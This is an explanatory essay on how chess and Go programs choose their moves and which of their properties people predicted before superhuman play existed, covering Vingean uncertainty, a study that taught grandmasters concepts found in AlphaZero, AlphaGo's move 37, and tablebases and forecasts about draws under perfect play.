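# Which properties of a superhuman policy can humans predict before training?

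## How the programs work, and what counts as predicting them

Chess and Go are two-player games in which both players see the whole board and chance plays no part. A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the king cannot escape. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who occupies or surrounds more of the board at the end wins. Computers passed people at chess before they did at Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, though only by 3½ points to 2½, and by 2006 programs on ordinary desktop computers were clearly winning matches against top players. In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

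Play is superhuman when it is reliably stronger than the best humans' play under normal match conditions. People made many predictions about such play before it existed, and we can now compare them with the games. Comparing them fairly requires knowing something about how the programs choose their moves, because a forecaster could know much more in advance about some kinds of program than about others.

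### One position, three moves

A policy is the rule by which a player or program chooses an action in each situation. The objective is the quantity that designers build or train a program to maximise. In these games, it is usually the result. A chess position shows how the two relate. Letters name the columns of the board and numbers name the rows. White has a king on b6 and a queen on d7, Black has only a king on a8, and it is White's turn. Moving the queen to d8 is checkmate. Moving it to c7 is a blunder because Black's king is not under attack but has no legal move, which is stalemate, a draw. Moving it to d1 also wins, but one move later, because Black's only move is to b8 and the queen can then give checkmate on d8.

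If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the moves to d8 and d1 are worth the same, and the move to c7 is worth less. Someone who knows only the objective, and that the program is strong, can predict that it will not play c7, but cannot predict which winning move it will play. Writers on AI call this mix of confidence about the outcome and doubt about the action Vingean uncertainty.

To find out that c7 is a mistake, a program has to look ahead. Counting material (the pieces each side has left) does not help, because White is a queen ahead after all three moves. Tree search tries a move, then the replies, then the replies to those. Most games are too long, and have too many legal moves at each turn, for it to search to the end. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, give a typical chess position about 35 legal moves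 and a game about 80 turns; for Go, their figures are about 250 and 150. So a program must skip most moves, stop early and estimate which side has the better position. The kinds of program differ mainly in where that estimate comes from.

### Chess engines with hand-written evaluation

In Deep Blue and the early versions of Stockfish, a free chess program, the estimate came from people. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the Stockfish of 2016 in detail. Its programmers wrote a long list of features: the value of each piece, the squares it stands on, its freedom to move, the structure of the pawns, the safety of the king. Each feature φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, which the programmers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the evaluation is the weighted sum

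v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The search, called minimax, applies this sum to positions many moves ahead and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the best move for itself. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot change the answer. For example, once the search has found mate on d8, it can skip the remaining queen moves because none can be better. People also supplied rules of thumb about which lines to cut short, a book of opening moves, and tables of perfect play for positions with six or sometimes seven pieces.

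Deep Blue had the same general design. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, credit its success partly to a complex evaluation function, special chips and massively parallel computing (*Deep Blue*, 2001). One aim of the chips was to encode every evaluation term in the chess books, according to slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. The machine searched 200 million positions a second on average.

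A forecaster who could inspect such a program could learn a lot from its code, including the numerical value it assigned to a bishop. Its moves were harder to predict because they also depended on the search.

### Monte Carlo programs for Go

Nobody managed to write a comparable sum for Go, so programs instead played a position out to the end many times with more or less random moves and averaged the results. In the chess position above, every playout after d8 is a win and every playout after c7 is a draw. After d1, random play sometimes leads to mate and sometimes loses the queen, so the average falls between 0 and +1, which underrates the move. Monte Carlo tree search gradually corrects this. It keeps a tree of the moves tried so far and runs more of the later playouts through the promising branches, so good replies count for more and the estimate for d1 rises towards +1.

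Coulom's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* traces the idea to a 1993 program and dates its success to 2006 on small boards and 2007 on the full board. These programs still used human knowledge. Their playouts followed heuristics for standard patterns, as the software maker SmartGo explains. Programmers also hand-designed the features that steered both the playouts and the tree, but they did not supply an overall judgement of who was ahead.

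### Networks trained by self-play

AlphaGo replaced most of the hand-made parts with neural networks, which are large adjustable formulas fitted to examples. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability, and its value network estimates who will win.

DeepMind first trained the policy network of the original AlphaGo on 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then improved through self-play, in which it played earlier copies and training made the winner's moves more likely. DeepMind used games played by this improved network to train the value network. Silver and colleagues report that the policy network that imitated humans worked better inside the search than the one improved by self-play, presumably because human players consider a wider range of good moves. AlphaGo therefore still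 used the imitation network when it beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. This matters for judging forecasts because any likeness between its play and human play was partly built in.

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started a single network from random settings and let it play 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. Before each move the program ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations, with the network's own estimate in place of random playouts. Each simulation goes first to the move with the highest value of

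Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average estimated result of the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of visits it has had, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

In the earlier chess position, a badly trained network might give the stalemating move to c7 a probability of 0.6 and the mating move to d8 only 0.1. After four visits, three to c7 and one to d8, and with c = 1, the stalemating move scores 0 + 0.6 × 2 / 4 = 0.3. The mating move scores 1 + 0.1 × 2 / 2 = 1.1, so the search visits it next. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards the share of visits each move received, and its value estimate towards the actual result of the game. The next round of games starts with a better network, which improves the search.

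AlphaZero applied this method to chess, to shogi (Japanese chess) and to Go. In their paper on it Silver and colleagues list what people supplied:

- the rules, including how to score a finished game;
- a network shaped to fit the grid of the board;
- the typical number of legal moves, which set the amount of random exploration;
- a limit on the length of games.

AlphaZero also stopped using the symmetries of the Go board, which AlphaGo Zero had used. "No human knowledge" therefore refers to games and strategy, since people still chose the objective, the type of network and the form of search. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

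Two public projects followed the recipe. Leela Chess Zero grew out of AlphaZero, according to *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020). The other, KataGo, plays Go. It also starts from random play without human games, but Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gave it some Go concepts as inputs, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones and whether a standard chasing sequence captures it. Wu also trained it to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. In shorter test runs, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength without the Go concepts and two small endgame shortcuts, and about 1.65 times as much without the score and ownership predictions. The approach is still current. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes AlphaZero as its framework and KataGo as its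 closest practical precedent.

A forecaster can use the rules, the objective, the training method and what weaker players have already learned about the game, but these programs come with no list of piece values or maxims to read beforehand. If AlphaZero plays like a human in some respect, imitation cannot be the reason.

### Elo ratings

Claims about strength usually come as Elo ratings. Arpad Elo devised them for chess in the 1950s, and the World Chess Federation has used them since 1971, according to the computer scientist and chess master Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*. Only differences count. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

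E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. DeepMind's tests gave AlphaGo Zero, after a longer run of 40 days with a larger network, a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, a sister program that had started from human games, got 4,858. The difference is 327, so E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.8175)) ≈ 0.87, or 87 points from 100 games. In an actual match of 100 games AlphaGo Zero won 89. That is close, considering that the ratings came from games at five seconds a move and the match allowed two hours.

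An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. In chess, 0.87 could mean 74 wins, 26 draws and no losses in 100 games. Ratings from separate groups of players, such as the 5,185 in DeepMind's Go tests and a chess grandmaster's 2,800, can't be compared.

### What there is to predict, and from what

Strength is one property of a policy among several, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the next. For chess and Go programs the main ones are:

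- the result, both against humans and between two perfect players;
- the size of the advantage, for instance how large a head start a human would need;
- what the program will give up for each piece;
- how much risk it takes when ahead or behind, given that only the result counts;
- its openings and its style;
- how its play changes when the rules change;
- its weaknesses, including any that a much weaker opponent could exploit.

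Forecasts about these have come from three places. One is dated statements by experts. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet the AI pioneer John McCarthy and a colleague $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978, and he won the deciding match that year 4½ to 1½. Because the bet had a date, a deadline and a test, it is unusually good evidence of what one expert believed, though it does not show whether his reasons were sound.

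Other forecasts are deductions from the objective or the rules. The prediction that a strong program will avoid stalemate on c7 is nearly certain, but many deductions are much looser. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a version of chess without castling, the move that brings the king to safety. One can plausibly argue from this rule that exposed kings will lead to more attacking play, or that players whose own kings are exposed will not dare to attack. Such a deduction is worth something only if the person making it committed to one side before seeing the games.

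The remaining source is extrapolation from weaker programs. Regan recounts that in 1990 Feng-hsiung Hsu, later one of Deep Blue's builders, and colleagues forecast that a machine examining a billion positions a second would look 14 to 15 turns ahead and reach an Elo rating of 3400. This forecast is precise, but it applies only to a machine of that speed. Deep Blue ran at a fifth of that speed, so its results against Kasparov could not directly test the predicted rating.

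The three overlap. Hsu's figure, for example, is both a dated expert statement and an extrapolation. It matters which one a prediction mainly depends on, because a trend can fail for reasons that don't affect a deduction.

### Hindsight and selection

Much of what people now repeat about expectations is weaker evidence than Levy's bet. The best-known example is the belief that a computer win over a Go professional was at least ten years away. Silver and colleagues reported this belief in 2016, and Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs, says much the same of experts in computer games, but both were writing after the event. The 2016 paper cites earlier work for the belief, so it is probably not an invention, but neither account gives anyone's probability. Shortly before the win, in 2013, Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud made a more modest claim in *Monte Carlo Tree Search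 in Go*. They wrote that programs were still far weaker than the best humans and that the gap had shrunk a great deal, which describes the programs of 2013 rather than forecasting later ones. The ten-year figure also concerns only timing, so someone could have been wrong by ten years about the date and still right about every feature of the play.

People may also misremember their earlier views. *AlphaZero*, an overview for the public by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), quotes Lee Sedol as saying he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities. He said this after a famous move in the second game had changed his mind. He may well have remembered correctly, but a view that someone reports only when giving it up is poor evidence of what they would have predicted.

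Surprises also get more space than confirmations. The same overview has one sentence on the familiar human ideas that AlphaZero rediscovered in chess and several paragraphs on what struck experts as new. Company announcements and news articles both tend to favor surprises, so a tally of published reactions would make the programs look less predictable than they were.

Finally, experts rarely all agreed, so they usually can't be judged right or wrong as a group. Levy could place his bet because McCarthy, who knew at least as much about computers, took the other side. Experts also disagreed about methods. Coulom says the 1993 Monte Carlo program was "not considered seriously", but its author, Bernd Brügmann, had thought the idea good enough to build.

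## Why the result is easier to predict than the moves

In the queen endgame, a forecaster could not tell whether the program would play d8 or d1, but could still predict a win because both moves win. In most positions, though, the forecaster cannot tell which moves win. A short argument shows that some of this ignorance is unavoidable when the program is a stronger player than the forecaster.

### Vinge's principle

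The argument takes its name from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he could not write the story of a mind much greater than his own. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a website about AI alignment and related subjects, applies it to Deep Blue. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a person could name, without help, the move Deep Blue would make in every position.
2. That person could sit down at a board and make those moves.
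3. The person would then play exactly as well as Deep Blue.
4. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot name all its moves.

Deep Blue's builders were much weaker chess players than their machine. Because they made it strong enough to beat Kasparov, they could not predict all its moves. But they knew how it chose moves, so they could predict that it would steer towards winning positions.

The argument applies only to people at the board "without help", since a second copy of Deep Blue could repeat a three-minute calculation in three minutes. A reader's comment under the entry objects that a person could work through the calculations on paper. That is possible in principle, but at 200 million positions a second, a three-minute move involves 36 billion positions, and a person who worked through one every second would need more than 1,100 years. The argument also applies only to games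 too complicated for people to play perfectly. Many children play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can play it better.

### What the argument leaves open

Vinge's principle rules out predicting every move, but it allows predicting most of them. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts 90% of a chess program's moves. The program makes about 40 moves a game, so if the errors are independent, the chance of predicting all of them is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Someone who played by these forecasts would depart from the program's choice about four times a game. One bad mistake can lose the game against a strong opponent, so this person could still lose to the program almost every time.

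A weaker player can also rule moves out, as with the stalemating move to c7. In a typical position with 35 legal moves, a competent player may see that 30 of them lose something for nothing. That leaves five candidates, even if the player has no idea which one the program will choose. Chess players can list every legal move, so their problem is milder than what writers on AI call cognitive uncontainability, where a smarter agent has options that people would not think of.

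Recognising a good move is also easier than finding one. Many players who cannot solve a chess problem can follow the solution when shown it, which is consistent with Vinge's argument.

The argument also gives no reason to expect the program to win. That confidence has to come from past results or from knowledge of how well the program searches. Deep Blue's builders knew in 1996 that their machine would try to win, but Kasparov beat it that year. When two copies of one program play each other, both try to win, so we can't predict the winner from the objective alone.

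### How someone can be sure of the result but not the moves

Under Vingean uncertainty, we know more about a game's result than about its moves. This seems odd at first, because the moves alone determine the result.

Suppose a beginner who has never heard of stalemate watches a strong program play the queen endgame. The beginner is sure the program will win, but thinks the moves to d8, d1 and c7 are equally likely. The beginner would forecast the next move in the same way for a player who chose among the three by rolling a die, but that player would stalemate instead of winning a third of the time, which the program would never do.

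The beginner's two beliefs about the program contradict each other, because a one-in-three chance that it plays c7 is a one-in-three chance of a draw. The beginner cannot notice this without working out that c7 leads to a draw. Grandmasters are in the same situation in positions too deep for them to work out, and they too can reasonably trust the program's record more than a prediction they make by weighing each of its possible moves.

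If the player with the die makes a move that looks bad, it probably is bad, but if a very strong program makes the same move, the observer has more likely missed something. How much more likely depends on how good the evidence is for the program's strength.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The size of the gap for the best human players can be measured. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) chose positions where they expected AlphaZero's play to reflect knowledge that people lacked. They tested four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, on these positions. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), adds the raw counts.

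The researchers needed unusual positions and chose them in several stages. They started with two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one should score about 61 points in 100 games against the other. They took positions from AlphaZero's games and kept those where the two versions' networks preferred different moves.

They then looked for what they call concepts. When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, z. A concept is a list of weights v, one for each of those numbers, with most of the weights at zero. To find one, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line it chose (+) with a line it rejected (−). They computed the v with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, that satisfied

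v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t of the two lines. Such a v picks out something that the chosen line has more of, for example active pieces, and the researchers did not have to know beforehand what it was. For things that AlphaZero's line avoids, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the concepts they found this way were either well known or useful in only one position, so they applied two filters. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the second, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct v more accurately from the network's responses to AlphaZero's games than from its responses to grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the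 original set.

Each puzzle for the grandmasters was a position that fitted one of the surviving concepts, and the correct answer was whatever AlphaZero played. In the first phase, each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without a verbal explanation or a label for the concept. The third phase tested them on new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random.

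| Grandmaster | Agreed with AlphaZero before teaching | Agreed after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives 44% for the last figure, which would be 7 of 16. Together, the four grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero on 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Picking at random among 35 legal moves would give about 3%, so the grandmasters did much better than chance even in positions chosen for their strangeness.

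The first column is the better evidence about prediction because it shows which moves some of the world's best players would choose without seeing the program's answers. It measures which moves they thought best, not which moves they thought AlphaZero would play. The difference is small for Vinge's argument, because a grandmaster who could predict AlphaZero's moves more accurately than this would do well to play them.

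The second column is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that puzzles vary in difficulty and that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for odd moves. All four received the lesson, so there was no control group. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The journal version reports a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because changes this uneven across 13 concepts imply at least 0.3 by the usual formula. With that larger error, the gain would still exceed what luck usually produces, but not by much.

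### The bishop on g5

In one puzzle from the first phase, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which follows the ordinary principles of bringing the pieces out and controlling the centre. AlphaZero moved the same bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3.

White seems to have wasted time. The position is now the one the grandmaster wanted, also with Black to move, except that Black has made an extra pawn move. AlphaZero's idea depends on that pawn. In the main line, Black castles, White's knight captures on d4, Black recaptures, and White's queen takes back. Black then moves a knight to g4, opening the line for the bishop behind it to attack the queen. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop.

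White has given up 9 points of material for 6 by the usual count. According to the analysis in Schut and colleagues, White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If the pawn had stayed on its original square, White would be losing.

To predict the move to g5, a player would have to see that a queen sacrifice four moves later works only with the pawn on h6. The grandmaster surely knew about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, since both are old ideas. It was harder to combine them in a quiet position where a normal move was available. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

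The journal version gives a second, similar example. White's queen and rooks are positioned to attack the black king, and most players would capture a pawn on the h-file with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board, which the researchers call the only plan that keeps the advantage. They suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also note that human players choose moves with a particular opponent and a clock in mind, whereas AlphaZero's training rewarded good play in general. These explanations are speculative, but the last illustrates how a grandmaster's choice may differ from a program's for reasons other than ignorance.

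### Agreement in ordinary positions

We can infer very little about a normal game from the 25%. The researchers kept only positions on which two superhuman versions of AlphaZero disagreed, then kept only concepts that an earlier version had mostly not learned, and then dropped concepts that human games expressed equally well. Each step removed positions in which a grandmaster would probably have found the program's move, and ordinary games are full of such positions. For example, players usually move a queen that is under attack and recapture when they lose a piece in an exchange.

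Measuring agreement in ordinary games takes some care. Regan (2015), in *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, compares players' moves with engines' moves to catch cheats. He leaves out the first eight turns of each game and positions where one side is overwhelmingly ahead. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides on the same kind of data, distinguishes two rates. One counts how often a player chose the move the engine listed first, and the other also counts moves the engine valued equally. In the queen endgame, a player who moves to d1 when the engine lists d8 first may not count as agreeing under the first rate, even without making a mistake.

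*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) directly measured how often several versions of Leela Chess Zero chose the same move as amateur players. No version matched more than 46% of the human moves. One strong version matched 40%, whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

Grandmasters probably agree with engines more often than this, because they overlook fewer good moves and study with engines. *Game Intelligence* (2023) observes that elite players commonly know the engine's top moves from their preparation, so some of their agreement is memory and would not have existed before engines did. The grandmasters' rate can't be extrapolated from the amateur figures, since a difference of 800 rating points did not change how often amateurs matched that version of Leela. The 40 to 46% range is best treated as a rough figure for club players in ordinary games, and probably a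 low one for grandmasters.

Some of the agreement comes from shared understanding, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the trained network's internal numbers. Two players who both consider king safety will often choose the same move.

The amateur figures also show that a move can be hard to predict even when the player is weaker than the predictor. Leela is far stronger than a player rated 1500 and still picks a different move more than half the time. Even AlphaGo's imitation network predicted human moves in Go only 57% of the time. People make mistakes that are hard to foresee, and many positions offer several moves of nearly equal value. So when a person fails to guess a program's move, the program may have found a deeper move or just picked one of several good ones.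 Vinge's argument concerns only the deeper moves, which are much more common in the Schut puzzles than in ordinary games.

### Move 37

The most famous case is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. Go players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which players traditionally thought gives the opponent too much territory along the side.

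*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes two accounts of the move from people at DeepMind. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research and was in Seoul for the match, recalled in a 2020 interview that Go players were so shocked they thought the operator might have placed the stone wrongly. Marc Lanctot was watching in London, where a colleague, Lucas Baker, was explaining the games to the staff. Baker paused, then tried to work out the reason for the move and told the room that he would not expect it in a human game. They were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would go, but AlphaGo won.

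Both accounts date from years later and rely on memories of being surprised, but there is also a number that does not depend on memory. *Wired* reported in March 2016 that AlphaGo had put the probability of a human playing the move at one in ten thousand. The figure came from the policy network that imitated human players, so it estimates how often the players in the training data, strong players on an internet server, would choose that point in that position.

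The one-in-ten-thousand figure is an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, not the result of a survey. It does not measure the move's quality, the chance that AlphaGo would choose it, or the chance that a professional of Lee's strength would have found it. Such a low probability is also not very unusual. With 36 stones on the board, there are about 325 empty points. If twenty natural moves share 99% of the probability, the other 305 or so average about one in 30,000 each. Any Go position contains many moves that hardly anybody would play, mostly because they are terrible. This one was remarkable because a strong program chose it.

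A low probability makes the search slow to try a move but does not exclude it. AlphaGo chose which moves to examine with the same kind of formula as AlphaGo Zero, Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n). As an invented example, suppose the position is even, c = 1, and the first 10,000 visits have all gone to a natural move with P = 0.5 and an average result of 0. That move now scores 0.5 × 100 / 10,001, or about 0.005. A move with P = 0.0001 and no visits scores 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.01, so the search tries it next. If that visit gives a good result, say +0.1, the move's score rises to about 0.105 and the search keeps coming back to it. This is how a program can start from human habits and still settle on a move that those habits make very unlikely.

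Silver says Go players now regard the move as reasonable and part of what people know about the game. This fits the idea that people can recognise a good move they would not have found. However, some of the acceptance may be deference, since everyone who studies the move knows who played it and who won.

The first reactions are more informative about Vingean uncertainty. It is sensible to suspect an operator's error when there is little reason to trust the player, and AlphaGo had beaten Lee only once when the second game began. Someone who had seen AlphaGo win many games would have had better grounds for assuming that the move was good. Even then, the assumption could have been wrong in a particular game, as Lee's win in the fourth game showed.

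## Who wins with perfect play: draws, komi and solved endgames

An expert who cannot predict a strong program's moves may still be able to judge how a game between two perfect players would end. In chess, every position has one of three values: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both sides can force at least a draw. In Go, the value is a number of points. These values depend only on the rules, so people could form opinions about them long before strong programs existed. Computers have since calculated the exact values of some positions and a few whole games.

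### Working backwards from checkmate

A chess tablebase lists every position with a given set of pieces, along with its value and the length of the win. Programmers build it from the end of the game. With a white king and queen against a black king, there are 64 × 63 × 62, or about 250,000, ways to put three pieces on the board, and twice as many positions because either side may be to move. After discarding the illegal ones, the computer does the following:

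1. It marks every position in which Black is already checkmated as lost for Black.
2. It marks a position with White to move as won if at least one move leads to a position marked as lost for Black.
3. It marks a position with Black to move as lost if Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a position marked as won for White.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new. All the remaining positions are draws.

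In the queen endgame from earlier, the kings are on b6 and a8. Step 1 marks the position with the queen on d8, which is checkmate. Step 2 marks the position with the queen on d7 and White to move, because the queen can go to d8. Step 3 marks the position after the queen goes to d1, because Black's only move, to b8, allows mate on d8. The stalemate after the queen goes to c7 stays unmarked, and so a draw, because step 3 requires Black to have a legal move.

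When a capture removes a piece, the computer looks up the result in a table it has already completed for fewer pieces. Complete tables covered six pieces by 2005 and now cover seven. No step involves judgement, so a tablebase can show whether an expert's verdict was right.

### Three verdicts on endgames

In 1851 Kling and Horwitz published a defence for a lone knight against two bishops. The knight stands diagonally next to a corner, on b7 for example, with its king beside it. For more than a century, the standard view was that this set-up held the draw. The bishops could eventually drive the defender out, but the defender seemed able to rebuild the same position in another corner. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson computed the table for this endgame and found that the bishops win from nearly every position, although they may need 66 moves to capture the knight. They can break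 up the defence and stop the defender from rebuilding it. Under tournament rules, the defender can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which prevents the longest of these wins.

Experts did better with queen against rook. They had long considered it a win, and the tablebase confirms this. With perfect play, the queen needs at most 31 moves from any winning position to capture the rook or give checkmate. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat Thompson's program, which used the tablebase to defend. He started from a position that could be won in 31 moves and failed to win in 50. The program often moved its rook far from its king, which textbooks advised against. Browne studied the endgame, tried again from another position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. He had been right that the endgame was a win but had underestimated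 how hard it was to play.

In the third case, having an extra pawn can lose the defender the game. Two knights cannot force checkmate against a bare king, because taking away its last squares results in stalemate. If the defender also has a pawn, he still has a legal move, and the knights may have time to give mate. Early in the twentieth century, the Russian composer Alexey Troitzky worked out by hand when this succeeds. One knight blocks the pawn while the other helps the attacking king, and for each file he found how far the pawn may have advanced before the win stops being certain. For example, a black pawn on the d-file loses if White blocks it securely on d4 or earlier. Tablebases largely confirmed his analysis, even though some of the wins take 115 moves.

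Troitzky had an advantage over the people who judged the bishops. An analyst can prove a win by producing a winning method that others can check, but proving a draw requires an answer to every attempt to win, including attempts nobody has thought of. A position with a long, undiscovered win looks drawn, so a verdict of "drawn" is more likely to be wrong.

A position's value under perfect play can also be a poor guide to results between people. Rook and bishop against rook is usually a draw, but the grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won it in all 27 of his attempts.

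### Checkers and Othello

A tablebase for a whole game would usually be far too big. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues built tables for every position with ten or fewer pieces and searched forwards from the start until they reached them. In 2007 they completed the proof that checkers is a draw with perfect play. The proof needed only one strategy for each side that avoids losing, with one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so they did not have to visit every position.

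People had good reason to expect checkers to be a draw with perfect play. In 1889 the *New York Sun* scolded two chess masters for sinking below checkers, in which draws were the rule (reprinted in Winter, *Chess Draws*). Better evidence came in 2004, when the checkers programs Cake++ and KingsRow played 624 games and drew 620 of them. For checkers, then, inferring the result of perfect play from draws between strong players gave the right answer.

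*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved by computer that perfect play in Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions, leads to a draw. However, the first player can force a win in some games that look balanced, including Connect Four and losing chess. In losing chess, captures are compulsory and a player wins by running out of pieces. White can force a win by opening with the king's pawn one square forward. The ordinary chess board and pieces therefore do not guarantee a draw, so the case for a draw in normal chess has to come from the way it is played.

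### The starting position in chess

François-André Philidor, the leading chess player of the eighteenth century, thought moving first should be enough for White to win. A French treatise of 1786 called the game a draw. In 1842 Richard Penn, an English writer on chess, argued that perfect play must lead to a draw. Since the best players of the day still won and lost games, he reasoned that better players might be possible. His argument implies that games between much stronger players would end in draws more often.

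Most experts thought that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, with a few serious dissenters. In 1889 the world champion Wilhelm Steinitz wrote that all experts accepted the draw and that the first move was worth less than a pawn, according to the passage in Winter. He exaggerated the agreement, or at least it did not last. L. Roussy argued in 1919 that White wins, and so did the American master Weaver Adams in 1939. At the US Open the following year, Adams scored half a point from his four games as White and won all four as Black. In 1999 Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, still thought that White's advantage might be decisive.

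Later results support the majority. One study of a 2003 database compared games between players of similar rating. Below 2100, 32% of the games were draws, and White won 55% of the rest. At 2700 and above, 58% were draws, and White won 64% of the rest. As ratings rise, draws replace wins for both sides, and Black's wins disappear faster. We would expect this if the game is a draw but White starts a little closer to winning, so that Black can make fewer mistakes before losing. If the starting position were a win for White that strong players were getting close to finding, White's wins should start to replace the draws.

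Play is still stronger in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines. In the late stages of the correspondence world championship between 2010 and 2013, 82% of 1,512 games were draws, and by 2019 the draw rate in top-level play had reached 97%.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on chess engines, tried to measure how far White is from winning by having engines play from altered starting positions. On his scale, a clean extra pawn counts as 1. He estimated in 2021 that a side needs an advantage of about 0.7 before a win becomes more likely than a draw, and that White starts with 0.2. An extra move is worth about 0.4, so White would still have only 0.6 after making two moves in a row at the start. These figures are consistent with Steinitz's comparison with a pawn.

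Two top engines starting from the normal position would draw nearly every game, so tournament organisers choose openings that favour one side, often close to the border between a draw and a win, and have each engine play both sides. If both engines win with the better side, the pair of games is tied 1–1. If one engine wins with the better side and draws with the worse one, it wins the pair 1½–½. Wins in these tournaments are therefore weak evidence about the result of perfect play from the normal starting position.

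All this is strong evidence that chess is a draw, but nobody has proved it. Chess has more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, at least 10¹⁶ times as many as Othello. The two bishops also show how the evidence could mislead. Seven-piece tablebases contain forced wins of more than 500 moves. If White had a win that long from the starting position, and neither people nor engines could find it, their games would still end in draws. Such a win seems unlikely, because it would have to work against all of Black's many openings, but high draw rates cannot rule it out.

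### Capablanca's deadline

If chess is a draw, one might expect the best players to eventually stop beating each other. Emanuel Lasker, who lost the world title to José Raúl Capablanca in 1921, wrote around then that chess would soon suffer "the death of the draw".

In a 1928 article that Winter quotes in translation, Capablanca said that he had once given chess at most 50 years before it was played out, and two or three years later only 25. He now thought that within ten years half a dozen players would be able to draw practically whenever they liked. The earlier figures come from his own recollection, and in 1922 he had told *The Times* that he never said chess had reached its limit. The ten-year forecast is the one to judge, since he published it with a deadline.

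Capablanca explained his reasons most clearly in his account of the Moscow tournament of 1925, reprinted by Friedel (2025) in *Capablanca and the question of draws*. Near the end of the tournament, he could not see how anyone could beat him if he only wanted a draw. He thought players were becoming invincible through sheer knowledge. Alekhine, for example, knew every tournament game of the past 25 years at the age of 33. Most of this progress had come in the last 20 years, and Capablanca feared that if it continued, chess would become like draughts (checkers).

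Capablanca's deadline passed in 1938. That November, eight of the world's leading players met in the AVRO tournament in the Netherlands, and Capablanca lost four of his fourteen games. In 2018, ninety years after his article, all twelve games at the normal time limit in the world championship match were draws, but elite players still beat each other in other events. Decisive games nearly disappeared in correspondence chess, where engines do much of the analysis. Capablanca was probably right that chess is a draw with perfect play and that draws would become more common. He was wrong about how quickly this would happen, and he expected players to achieve through memory and technique what they achieved only with machines.

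### Komi

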